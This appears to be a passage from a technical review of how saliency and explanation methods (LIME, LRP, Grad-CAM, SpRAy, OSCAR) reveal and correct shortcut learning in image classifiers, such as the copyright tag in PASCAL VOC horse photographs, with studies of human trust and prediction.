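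More importantly, the experiment did not include a good classifier. All 27 people judged a bad one, so lower trust was the right answer, but explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same table. Testing whether LIME helps people tell good classifiers from bad ones would require showing them both.

Ribeiro and colleagues did this in another experiment with text classifiers. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first relied partly on features such as message headers and the names of frequent posters, while the second learned from posts with many of these features removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). People without training in machine learning saw explanations for both and had to choose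 the classifier that would do better in the real world. They did this well, though anyone going by accuracy on the held-out posts would have chosen the wrong one. Each setting had 100 participants, but again none of them chose without an explanation.

The husky classifier was also an easy case. Snow covers a large part of the picture, is easy to name, and is obviously not part of a wolf. The subjects were experts and had already seen the two mistakes that hinted at the shortcut, so their success is weak evidence of how well users would detect shortcuts they had not been led to suspect. The experiment measured trust with a single question. The subjects made no decisions with the classifier's help, so it did not measure reliance or joint performance.

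### Predicting what the classifier will say

Colin and colleagues later used the wolves and huskies to test whether people understood a classifier well enough to predict its answers, rather than whether they trusted it. Someone who has worked out that the classifier labels images with snow as "wolf" should predict "wolf" for a husky on snow.

Participants recruited online first studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted how it would label seven new ones. They did this three times. Some groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a heatmap might give away the answer without helping anyone understand the classifier. Each person was in only one of eight groups. One group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps of what generally catches the eye in a picture, computed without using the classifier. The other six groups each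 saw heatmaps from a different method. These methods did not include LIME, but they did include Occlusion, which, like LIME, hides parts of the picture.

Colin and colleagues ran three tasks, with about 240 people in each after excluding those who failed their checks. In the first, the classifier separated wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, it separated the leaves of two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape. The third used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. In the wolf and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the photographs shown, so a participant who just named the correct animal would score 50%.

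The table gives the share of the classifier's answers that each group predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. Bold figures are significantly higher than the figure for the group without heatmaps.

| Heatmap seen while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control (ignores the classifier) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
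| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |

The best heatmaps improved people's predictions on the wolves and huskies by 21 points. This supports the earlier finding about snow and removes some doubts about it, because the participants were not chosen for expertise and the groups with and without heatmaps were separate. However, participants were still looking for a rule, since they knew from the instructions that the classifier made mistakes and a practice session had taught them to use heatmaps to work out what it was doing. Anyone who failed the practice was excluded.

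Colin and colleagues' conclusion from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none seems too strong. Compared with participants given no explanation, the control group was only 3 points worse on the wolves and huskies and slightly better on the leaves.

No method was best at everything. Grad-CAM produces coarse blobs, which suit large features such as a snowy background, while plain gradients pick out fine detail such as the veins of a leaf. The plain gradient was the least useful method for the wolves but among the most useful for the leaves.

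None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues first checked whether the maps were inaccurate for these pictures, using a common test that removes the pixels a map marks as important and measures how far the classifier's output falls. Scores on this test did not explain the failure, and in the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful to people. Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which feature of that part. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their length, colour or outline. Consistent with this, the marked regions looked more alike between classes in the fox pictures than in the other two tasks. But there were only three tasks, and they differed in many other ways,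 so the explanation is plausible but not well established.

*CRAFT* (2022) tried to supply the missing "what" information. It breaks a network's internal activity down into recurring visual concepts and shows people example image fragments of each, with heatmaps of where they appear. On the same test, people who studied these explanations predicted 94.5% of the classifier's answers about wolves and huskies, compared with 82.5% for people who used Grad-CAM. On the foxes they predicted 52.2%, which is worse than with no explanation. Either the lack of "what" information was not the only reason people failed to predict the fox classifier, or these concepts did not capture what mattered.

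Some researchers now run the prediction test with language models instead of people because it is cheaper. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that on several text datasets, language models predicted more than 70% of a classifier's answers from the task description and class names alone, although half of those answers were wrong. Adding explanations changed their predictions little. When the class names were replaced with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was one that only revealed the hidden names. A high score in such a test therefore doesn't mean that the explanation would help a person.

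Colin and colleagues did not ask about trust, which is different from being able to predict a classifier. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) measured both in studies of biased models with 818 non-experts. Visualisations that helped people understand the models also lowered their trust, which fits what happened with the huskies. But *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations with different amounts of detail that looked informative but was distracting or incomplete, and found that such detail can lead people to support a model that doesn't deserve it. The husky explanations showed only a few patches of snow, which left little room for distracting detail.

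## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: finding a shortcut in a dataset

Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the snow shortcut themselves, but a shortcut can also stay hidden in a dataset that thousands of people use. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. A classifier trained on it recognised some horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, a tag that nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

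### The tag

The PASCAL VOC image dataset has labels for 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse photographs come from one horse-themed website and carry the site's copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. The tag appears in both the training and test photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network that had first been trained on ImageNet. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, describes the edges in small patches of the picture and summarises these descriptions for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quarters. A linear model then uses these summaries to decide whether the picture contains a horse. The table gives each classifier's average precision, which is 100% when every photograph with the object scores higher than every photograph without it.

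| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Cow | 47.60% | 61.10% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |
| Average of all 20 kinds | 59.99% | 72.12% |

In hindsight, the horse score looks suspicious because the older classifier is only one point behind on horses but 13 to 34 points behind on the other three animals. But without further evidence, a reader of this table could just as well conclude that horses are easy to recognise.

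For a tagged horse photograph, the network's saliency map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

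These edits are strong evidence about the edited pictures, but there were only a few. Across all horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's average map is strongest at the bottom and in the bottom left corner. The classifier also found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. The tag had little effect on the network's results, which suggests that the tagged photographs were not simply easier for some other reason.

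Four fifths of the horse photographs don't have a copyright tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues overstate its role when they write that the classifier relied mainly on it. Many of the untagged photographs show riding competitions, and in those the classifier often used the hurdles.

They suggest two reasons why only the older classifier learned the tag. The older classifier describes each part of the picture separately, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use. The neural network had already learned about horses and zebras from ImageNet, so it had better features available. They did not test either explanation. Neural networks can also rely on the tag. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network on five of the PASCAL VOC classes, and its saliency maps also marked the tag.

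The Fisher vector classifier had also learned a background shortcut. It recognised boats by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced the maps in this study. Unlike LIME, LRP uses the classifier's internal weights. It needs only one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to divide it among the pixels.

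A network computes its score in layers, in which each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before. LRP starts with the final score, say 6 for "horse", and calls it the relevance of the output. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ × *w*ᵢⱼ.

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* in the later layer, *x*ᵢ is the signal from unit *i* in the earlier layer, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The fraction is unit *i*'s share of the total input to *j*. The outer sum adds up the relevance *i* receives from all the later units. Since the shares for each *j* add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

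In an invented example, two units, A and B, have relevances of 4 and 2, and three earlier units feed into them. One earlier unit responds to the tag with a signal of 2, and the other two respond to the horse and the grass with signals of 1 each.

| Earlier unit | Contribution to A | Part of A's relevance | Contribution to B | Part of B's relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6/8 × 4 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 3 |
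| Horse | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2/8 × 4 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Grass | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The tag accounts for half of the score. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives the heatmap.

The basic rule breaks down when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule assigns relevances of 50 and −49. LRP therefore comes in several versions:

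- The ε-rule adds a small number to the sum. With 0.1 added, the relevances are 25 and −24.5. They are less extreme, but half of the unit's relevance has disappeared.
- The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. With the settings used for the neural network here, the positive contribution gets 2 and the negative one gets −1, so the total is still 1.

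The choice of LRP rule affects how the relevance maps look. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ε-rule in one step and then spread the relevance evenly over each image patch, which makes its maps coarser than the network's. Some of the visible difference between the two classifiers' maps therefore comes from the method. The edited photographs are important because removing a tag and running the classifier again doesn't involve any LRP rule.

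### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, the method that helped people most with the wolves and huskies, works on a late layer of a convolutional network. Such a layer consists of many feature maps, which are small grids that show how strongly the network detects some pattern at each place. Grad-CAM asks how much the class score would change if a feature map became slightly stronger, and uses the answer as that map's weight:

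*α*ₖ = (1/*N*) × Σₚ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*)

heatmap(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*p*))

*A*ₖ(*p*) is the value of feature map *k* at place *p*, *y* is the score for the class, and *N* is the number of places in the grid. The weight *α*ₖ is therefore the average gradient of the score over the map. The heatmap is the sum of the weighted feature maps with negative values set to zero, so it shows only evidence in favour of the class.

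Suppose a network has three feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first has a value of 4 at the bottom left, where the tag is, and an average gradient of 0.5. The second has a value of 2 in both right-hand cells, where the horse is, and an average gradient of 0.2. The third responds to a wheel-like shape at the top left with a value of 3, and its average gradient is −0.3 because wheels lower the score for "horse". The heatmap then has 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 at the bottom left and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in each cell on the right. The top left gets 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9, which is set to 0.

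Unlike LRP relevances, these values don't add up to the class score. They are also coarse. In ResNet-50, the last feature maps of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Software smoothly enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, so a small tag shows up as a wide blob.

### Clustering the maps with SpRAy

A person who looks at the maps for ten random horse photographs will probably see the tag, because the chance that none of the ten has it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If a cue appeared in 2% of the photographs, the chance of missing it in ten would be 82%. The maps for photographs without the cue could all look sensible. Checking every map would solve this, but few people will look at thousands of maps for each class.

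Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the maps automatically. It has five steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of one class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Each map is now a list of 400 numbers.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Work out from these links how many separate groups the maps form, and assign each map to a group.
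5. Look at the photographs and maps in each group, especially in groups nobody expected.

Step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for each unlinked pair, and *D* lists how many links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of groups with no links between them.

If three maps mark the horse and two mark the tag, and each map is linked to every other map in its group but to none outside it, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Real groups usually have some links between them. If one horse map is also linked to one tag map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is exactly zero, but there is still a large jump after the second. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for this jump, which they call the eigengap. They used a normalised version of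 *L*, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps formed four groups. One marked the horse and rider, another marked the hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two marked the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The network's horse maps formed a single group. The photographs also formed a single group, because they have similar scenery and colour and the tag covers too few pixels to affect the grouping. The Fisher vector classifier gives the tag so much weight that it is one of the largest features in the maps, which is why grouping the maps reveals the shortcut.

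SpRAy can also help researchers choose which classes to look at first. Across the 20 classes, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher vector classifier's maps was lowest for horses and next lowest for boats, the two classes with the best-documented shortcuts.

Single maps had already revealed the horse tag, so finding it again is a weak test of SpRAy. The shortcut that SpRAy found in the neural network is a better test. The network needed square pictures, so the developers had filled the empty strips at the edges by repeating the photograph's outermost pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom. One group of aeroplane maps marked exactly these strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye.

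They confirmed the finding by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less than a random plain colour. In photographs without aeroplanes, strips of a fitting plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The strips were a minor shortcut, since the network did not depend mainly on them. But nobody could have found this shortcut by studying the original photographs, because the strips were not in them.

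Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies without human interaction, but only the grouping is automatic. A person still has to recognise that a group of maps marks a copyright tag and decide that this is a fault. Saliency maps can also be misleading, and any errors in them carry over into SpRAy's results.

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy under harder conditions. It used nine versions of five datasets, most of them with only 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In each version, every conflicting group made up 1% of the pictures. SpRAy had to label each picture by whether it contained the spurious feature. It produced no usable labels on four of the nine versions, including both in which gender was correlated with hair colour. Gender shows in the beard, hairstyle, make-up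 and chin shape all at once, rather than in one fixed place like a tag, so the maps don't fall into clear groups. Some of the successes needed extensive tuning, and according to the study, someone who did not already know the spurious feature probably could not have repeated them. SpRAy might work better as a warning than these results suggest, because labelling every picture correctly is harder than noticing that a shortcut exists.

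### Other ways to detect a shortcut

Other detectors start from something the developer already knows or suspects, and they differ in how much that is.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by subgroup | A suspected cue, labelled in every test picture, and enough conflicting images | Any cue that nobody has thought of |
| Masking the object or background | The outline of the object in every picture | Which property of the remaining region the model uses |
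| Counterfactual edits | Software that makes realistic edits, and a person to judge them | Cues that the software does not change clearly or separately |
| SpRAy | A saliency map for every picture, and a person to interpret the groups | Cues with no fixed place in the picture |
| OSCAR | Labels for a suspected attribute, balanced training data, and pictures that line up | Cues unrelated to that attribute |

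Accuracy by subgroup is the most direct measure, because it counts the errors that the shortcut causes. It works well on Waterbirds, where every background has a label, but it becomes unreliable when there are few conflicting images. In one dataset from the *Reproducibility study*, the task was to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. The images differed in colour between hospitals, and nearly all the cancer images came from one of them. The network was right on 99.0% of the validation images but on only 55.3% of a test set with groups of equal size. The 200 validation images included just two from each conflicting group, so the measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

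A difference between subgroups can also suggest the wrong cause. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network recognised horses better in photographs with hurdles, which suggested that it used the hurdles, but its maps marked the horse and the rider's knees. These photographs show horses from the front in mid-jump, and that pose was probably easy for the network to recognise.

Masking means hiding the part of the picture that ought to matter and checking whether the classifier still works, so a researcher doesn't need a list of suspected cues. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays in *Mask of Truth*. They trained one set of models on full images and four other sets on masked images. The masked images showed either only the lungs or everything except the lungs, cut out along their outline or as a rectangle. A rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which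 a precise outline still reveals after the lungs are removed.

They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, models tested on the same kind of image they had trained on scored between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72, so the rest of the image contained useful information beyond those three facts.

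For all five conditions tested, the models trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the precisely cut-out lungs, their AUC for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) was near or below chance.

Sourget and colleagues take these results as a sign of shortcuts, which is plausible but not certain. Fluid can collect just outside the lung outline, and an enlarged heart, another of the five conditions, lies between the lungs. Both are legitimate evidence that an "only lungs" mask removes. Performance recovered when the researchers widened the visible area around the lungs, so some of the useful information lay close by. The models trained on full images were also tested on X-rays with large black areas, which were absent from their training data and may have lowered their performance. Models trained on images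 without lungs avoid this last problem and are better evidence, but they show only what a model can learn from the rest of the image, which may differ from what a model trained on full images uses.

Eye photographs gave nearly the opposite pattern. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Models trained and tested on only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for full photographs and 0.58 for photographs without the disc. By this test, the models use the right region. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in one class only, the AUC of the disc models rose to 1.0. These models evidently respond to the size of the disc, so a model can use the right region and still rely on a property that doctors do not accept as a sign of glaucoma by itself.

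A counterfactual edit changes a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, so the difference between the two pictures shows what mattered. The *Reproducibility study* gives an example from a classifier of smiling faces, trained on pictures in which smiling people usually had a bolder watermark. One edit makes the person smile. Another leaves the mouth unchanged and makes the watermark bolder, which reveals the shortcut and shows that the boldness of the watermark matters, not just where it is.

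Lapuschkin and colleagues made edits of this kind by hand when they removed the tag from pictures or pasted it in, but they had to know about the tag first. Software can search for edits without that knowledge. Faint noise, invisible to people, can also change a network's answer, but such an edit explains nothing, so current methods use an image generator to keep the edited picture realistic. Someone still has to judge the results, and if one edit changes both the mouth and the watermark, it doesn't show which of them the classifier used.

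All these methods rely at some point on a person recognising the cue. In medical images this may be impossible, because networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan while clinicians generally cannot. OSCAR, a method that Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compares three models instead of asking a person to interpret a map:

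- the model under test, for example one that detects pleural effusion;
- a model trained to recognise the suspected attribute, for example the patient's sex;
- a baseline for the original task, trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are not linked.

OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions for each model by how strongly its saliency maps mark them. It takes the median rank of each region over all test images. Then it measures whether the tested model and the attribute model rank the regions alike, beyond what the baseline explains. This measure is the partial correlation:

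*ρ* = (*r*ₜₐ − *r*ₜᵦ × *r*ₐᵦ) ÷ √((1 − *r*ₜᵦ²) × (1 − *r*ₐᵦ²))

The three *r* values are ordinary correlations between the rankings of the tested model (t), the attribute model (a) and the baseline (β). If the tested model and the attribute model correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with the baseline at 0.5, then *ρ* = (0.8 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.73. Most of their agreement remains after accounting for the baseline. If the tested model and the attribute model had correlated at only 0.25, *ρ* would be 0.

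Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models trained with heavily skewed sets of face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between the attribute and the label. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers added more images that broke the link, worst-group accuracy rose and the correlation fell, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. OSCAR therefore responds to how strong the shortcut is, at least when the researchers create the link themselves.

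They also checked a common alternative, testing whether the attribute can be read from a model's internal features. For the faces, a simple classifier could read gender from the features of the skewed ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.982, and from those of the balanced baseline with an AUC of 0.972. This test can't distinguish the two models because a model can contain information about an attribute without using it for its answers.

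OSCAR's evidence is a correlation, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge, and two models can use the same region for different reasons. Its significance test may also overstate the correlation's significance. The test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a Grad-CAM map have similar values because the map is enlarged from a much coarser grid.

Achara and colleagues say that OSCAR needs no annotation of the shortcut. It doesn't need an outline of the region, but it does need training data labelled for the attribute, such as sex or age, so somebody must already suspect that attribute. To find the horse tag with OSCAR, a researcher would first have had to label which photographs had a tag, and so would already have known about it.

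## Plant-disease classifier: correcting the model and measuring trust

The horse classifier still used the copyright tag after researchers discovered this shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues tried to remove a shortcut from a network that sorted sugar beet leaves into healthy and infected. The network recognised infected leaves largely by the gel they lay on, so the researchers marked the gel as irrelevant and retrained the network. In a separate experiment, they tested whether people trust a model that gives right answers for wrong reasons.

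### The gel under the leaves

The disease was Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal infection. The researchers sprayed plants with spores, punched discs out of the leaves 9 to 19 days later, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. They photographed each disc on five consecutive days, which gave 504 images of healthy tissue and 1,906 of infected tissue. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

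One network received hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light from violet to near-infrared. A second network received colour images made from three of these bands. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing scores 50% even though most leaves are infected. The hyperspectral network reached 99% and the colour network 89%.

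A score of 99% looked suspicious for a task in which many infected leaves look healthy. The researchers made Grad-CAM maps and grouped them with a variant of SpRAy. The hyperspectral network's maps marked the leaf when it was healthy but the agar when the leaf was infected, even if the spots were clearly visible. Measurements showed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. But leaves in a field don't lie on agar, so a rule based on it would be useless there.

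### The "right for the right reasons" loss

A plant biologist decided that the background is never a valid reason for a diagnosis. This one rule gave a mask for every image, with 0 on the leaf and 1 everywhere else. The researchers then retrained the networks with a modified version of a loss that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had proposed in 2017:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ *c*ₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ_d × ∂/∂*h*ₙ_d Σₖ *c*ₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

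- The first term rewards right answers. *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class *k* for image *n*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. This is the ordinary training loss, with class weights *c*ₖ to make up for the shortage of healthy leaves.
- The second term penalises wrong reasons. *h*ₙ_d is the network's activity at position *d* in its last convolutional layer, and the derivative measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change there. The mask *A* keeps only the background positions.
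- The third term adds up the squares of the network's weights *θ*ᵢ, which discourages large weights.

λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. The 2017 version took the derivative with respect to each input pixel. Schramowski and colleagues instead took it with respect to the last convolutional layer, because Grad-CAM also uses that layer.

In an invented example, two tiny networks each receive a leaf signal and an agar signal, both equal to 1 for an infected leaf. Each network multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the products. Both sums are 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99 for "infected". If both class weights are 1, the derivative for the agar signal is the agar weight × (1 − 2 × 0.99).

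| | Mostly agar | Mostly leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf weight and agar weight | 0.6 and 4.0 | 4.0 and 0.6 |
| Right-answers term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Right-reasons term, before multiplying by λ₁ | 15.4 | 0.35 |
| Sum of squared weights | 16.36 | 16.36 |

Only the right-reasons term distinguishes the two networks, so it pushes training towards the leaf. It doesn't specify what to look for on the leaf, which is useful here because even experts can't say what a valid explanation looks like early in the disease.

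### Accuracy before and after

The researchers had no set of test images without the agar shortcut, so they also gave every hyperspectral test image the same plain background, using the average colour of either the backgrounds or the whole images.

| Balanced accuracy | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by average background | 81% | 87% |
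| Background replaced by average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour images | 89% | 87% |

After correction, the hyperspectral maps marked only the leaf, and often the spots themselves. The maps are weaker evidence than they seem that the model stopped using the background, because the training penalised almost the same quantity from which Grad-CAM computes them, and the researchers chose λ₁ by checking how the maps looked. A position over the leaf in a late layer can also carry information from the surrounding agar.

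Replacing the backgrounds is a better test because it changes the pictures. The uncorrected network's accuracy fell to chance with one replacement but was still 81% with the other, so it must have been able to use the leaf to some extent. The corrected network did better on both. Its accuracy still dropped from 95% by 8 and 13 points, either because it still relied partly on the background or because the edited pictures were unlike any it was trained on.

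The correction failed for the colour network. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable maps in all five training runs. Their explanation is that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the visible range, which colour images don't contain. For a penalty to work, the images must contain a core feature that the network can learn instead of the shortcut.

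The same loss also stopped a network from focusing on the tag in the horse photographs, and the network's test accuracy on five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs contain the tag too, so some of this drop may come from the network losing an easy source of correct answers.

Schramowski and colleagues also tried counterexamples, which work with any classifier. For each training picture, they added copies with the same label but with the irrelevant part changed at random. They tested this on pictures of clothing, where a patch in each training picture revealed the label. Without counterexamples, accuracy was 48% on test pictures with random patches. One counterexample per picture raised it to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the loss. A simulated annotator that never made mistakes supplied these corrections.

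### Corrections since then

Most datasets need a separate mask for each picture, and few doctors have time to draw thousands. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues make the masks with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. An expert writes only a short description of each class. The software picks the training images that the classifier labels with the most confidence, since shortcuts tend to raise confidence, and divides each image's saliency map into clusters. The vision-language model then uses the description to judge whether each cluster covers something relevant. The clusters it rejects become the mask for the "right for the right reasons" loss.

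The test used 1,000 knee X-rays, with a letter tag added to half of the images of healthy knees but only 2.5% of the images of arthritic ones. The table shows how well three OpenAI models performed as judges. A rejection counts as correct if the cluster contained part of a tag.

| Model that judged the clusters | Correct rejections | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 9 points |
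| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

With GPT-4o, average accuracy across the groups did not fall. Training on groups of equal size raised worst-group accuracy even more but considerably reduced overall accuracy. Eighteen people with a data science background compared saliency maps from before and after the correction. In 86% of cases, they found the later maps matched their expectations better. The study did not measure whether they would trust the corrected classifier more.

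Masks also can't separate features that occupy the same place, such as a tissue sample and its stain. Some newer corrections don't use masks. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five corrections on its small datasets, where a conflicting group usually had only eight training pictures.

| Correction | How it works | What it needs |
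|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | Group labels for some pictures |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors | Group labels for all pictures |
| P-ClArC | Removes the part of the network's internal activity that goes with the spurious feature | Labels for the spurious feature in some pictures |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for reacting to that part | The same labels |
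| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds edited pictures to the training set | An image generator, and an expert to judge the edits |

RR-ClArC resembles the "right for the right reasons" loss, but it penalises reliance on a concept rather than on a region, so it can target a colour tint that covers the whole image.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation automates the search for counterexamples. It edits training pictures to change the classifier's answer, and an expert decides whether each edit has also changed the correct label. In the earlier example of smiles and watermarks, the method would add an unsmiling face with a bolder watermark to the training set, labelled "not smiling". Because the method creates these conflicting images, it can work even when the original dataset has none.

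In the comparison, the corrections based on explanations (the last three in the table) generally did better than the other two, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. One reason is the shortage of conflicting images. Deep Feature Reweighting trains on equal numbers of images from each of four groups, and the smallest group has eight, so it can use only 32. The study also found that tuning any correction is unreliable when so few conflicting images are available for validation. Sidney Bender co-wrote both the comparison and the original paper on Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, so an independent test would be more convincing.

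### Does the order of examples distort people's corrections?

How well a model can be corrected depends on the quality of the feedback it gets, and an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues (2021) suggested that first impressions might distort this feedback. People who saw a system's errors early underrated it, while those who saw its successes early relied on it too much. Participants in that study could not correct the system's outputs, so in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested people who could.

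In their first experiment, 359 people saw 40 heavily blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The box was in the right place on 60% of the photographs, but the errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the group.

The order in which participants saw the errors made almost no difference. On average, participants' boxes covered 75% or 76% of the correct area in all three groups. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs where the classifier's box was misplaced. On these, the boxes of participants who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Average ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7 (*p* = 0.909).

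In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group, and in the second, 60% were correct for everyone. In the second session, all three groups covered 78% of the correct area, and the groups' ratings again did not differ significantly.

Difficulty affected participants' performance far more than order did. In the first experiment, they covered 88% of the correct area on easy photographs but only 62% on difficult ones. A biologist with a clear image and no time limit would probably do better. However, unlike recognizing a face, deciding whether part of an X-ray is relevant can be hard even for an expert.

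### Trust in a model with the wrong reasons

For their trust experiment, Schramowski and colleagues recruited 106 people through Facebook and a computer science students' forum. Participants saw black-and-white images of 3 × 3 pixels instead of leaves. They knew the correct rule: an image is positive if both top corners are white.

Each participant watched a simulated model classify 30 images and saw the correct label each time. The model was right on 50% of the first ten images, 70% of the next ten and 100% of the last ten. All participants saw the same images, answers and labels, but the explanations differed between three groups:

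- 33 people saw no explanations.
- 36 people saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. From the sixth image on, the dots marked the two top corners, which is the right rule.
- 37 people saw dots that settled on a wrong rule from the twelfth image on, marking the two pixels at the top right.

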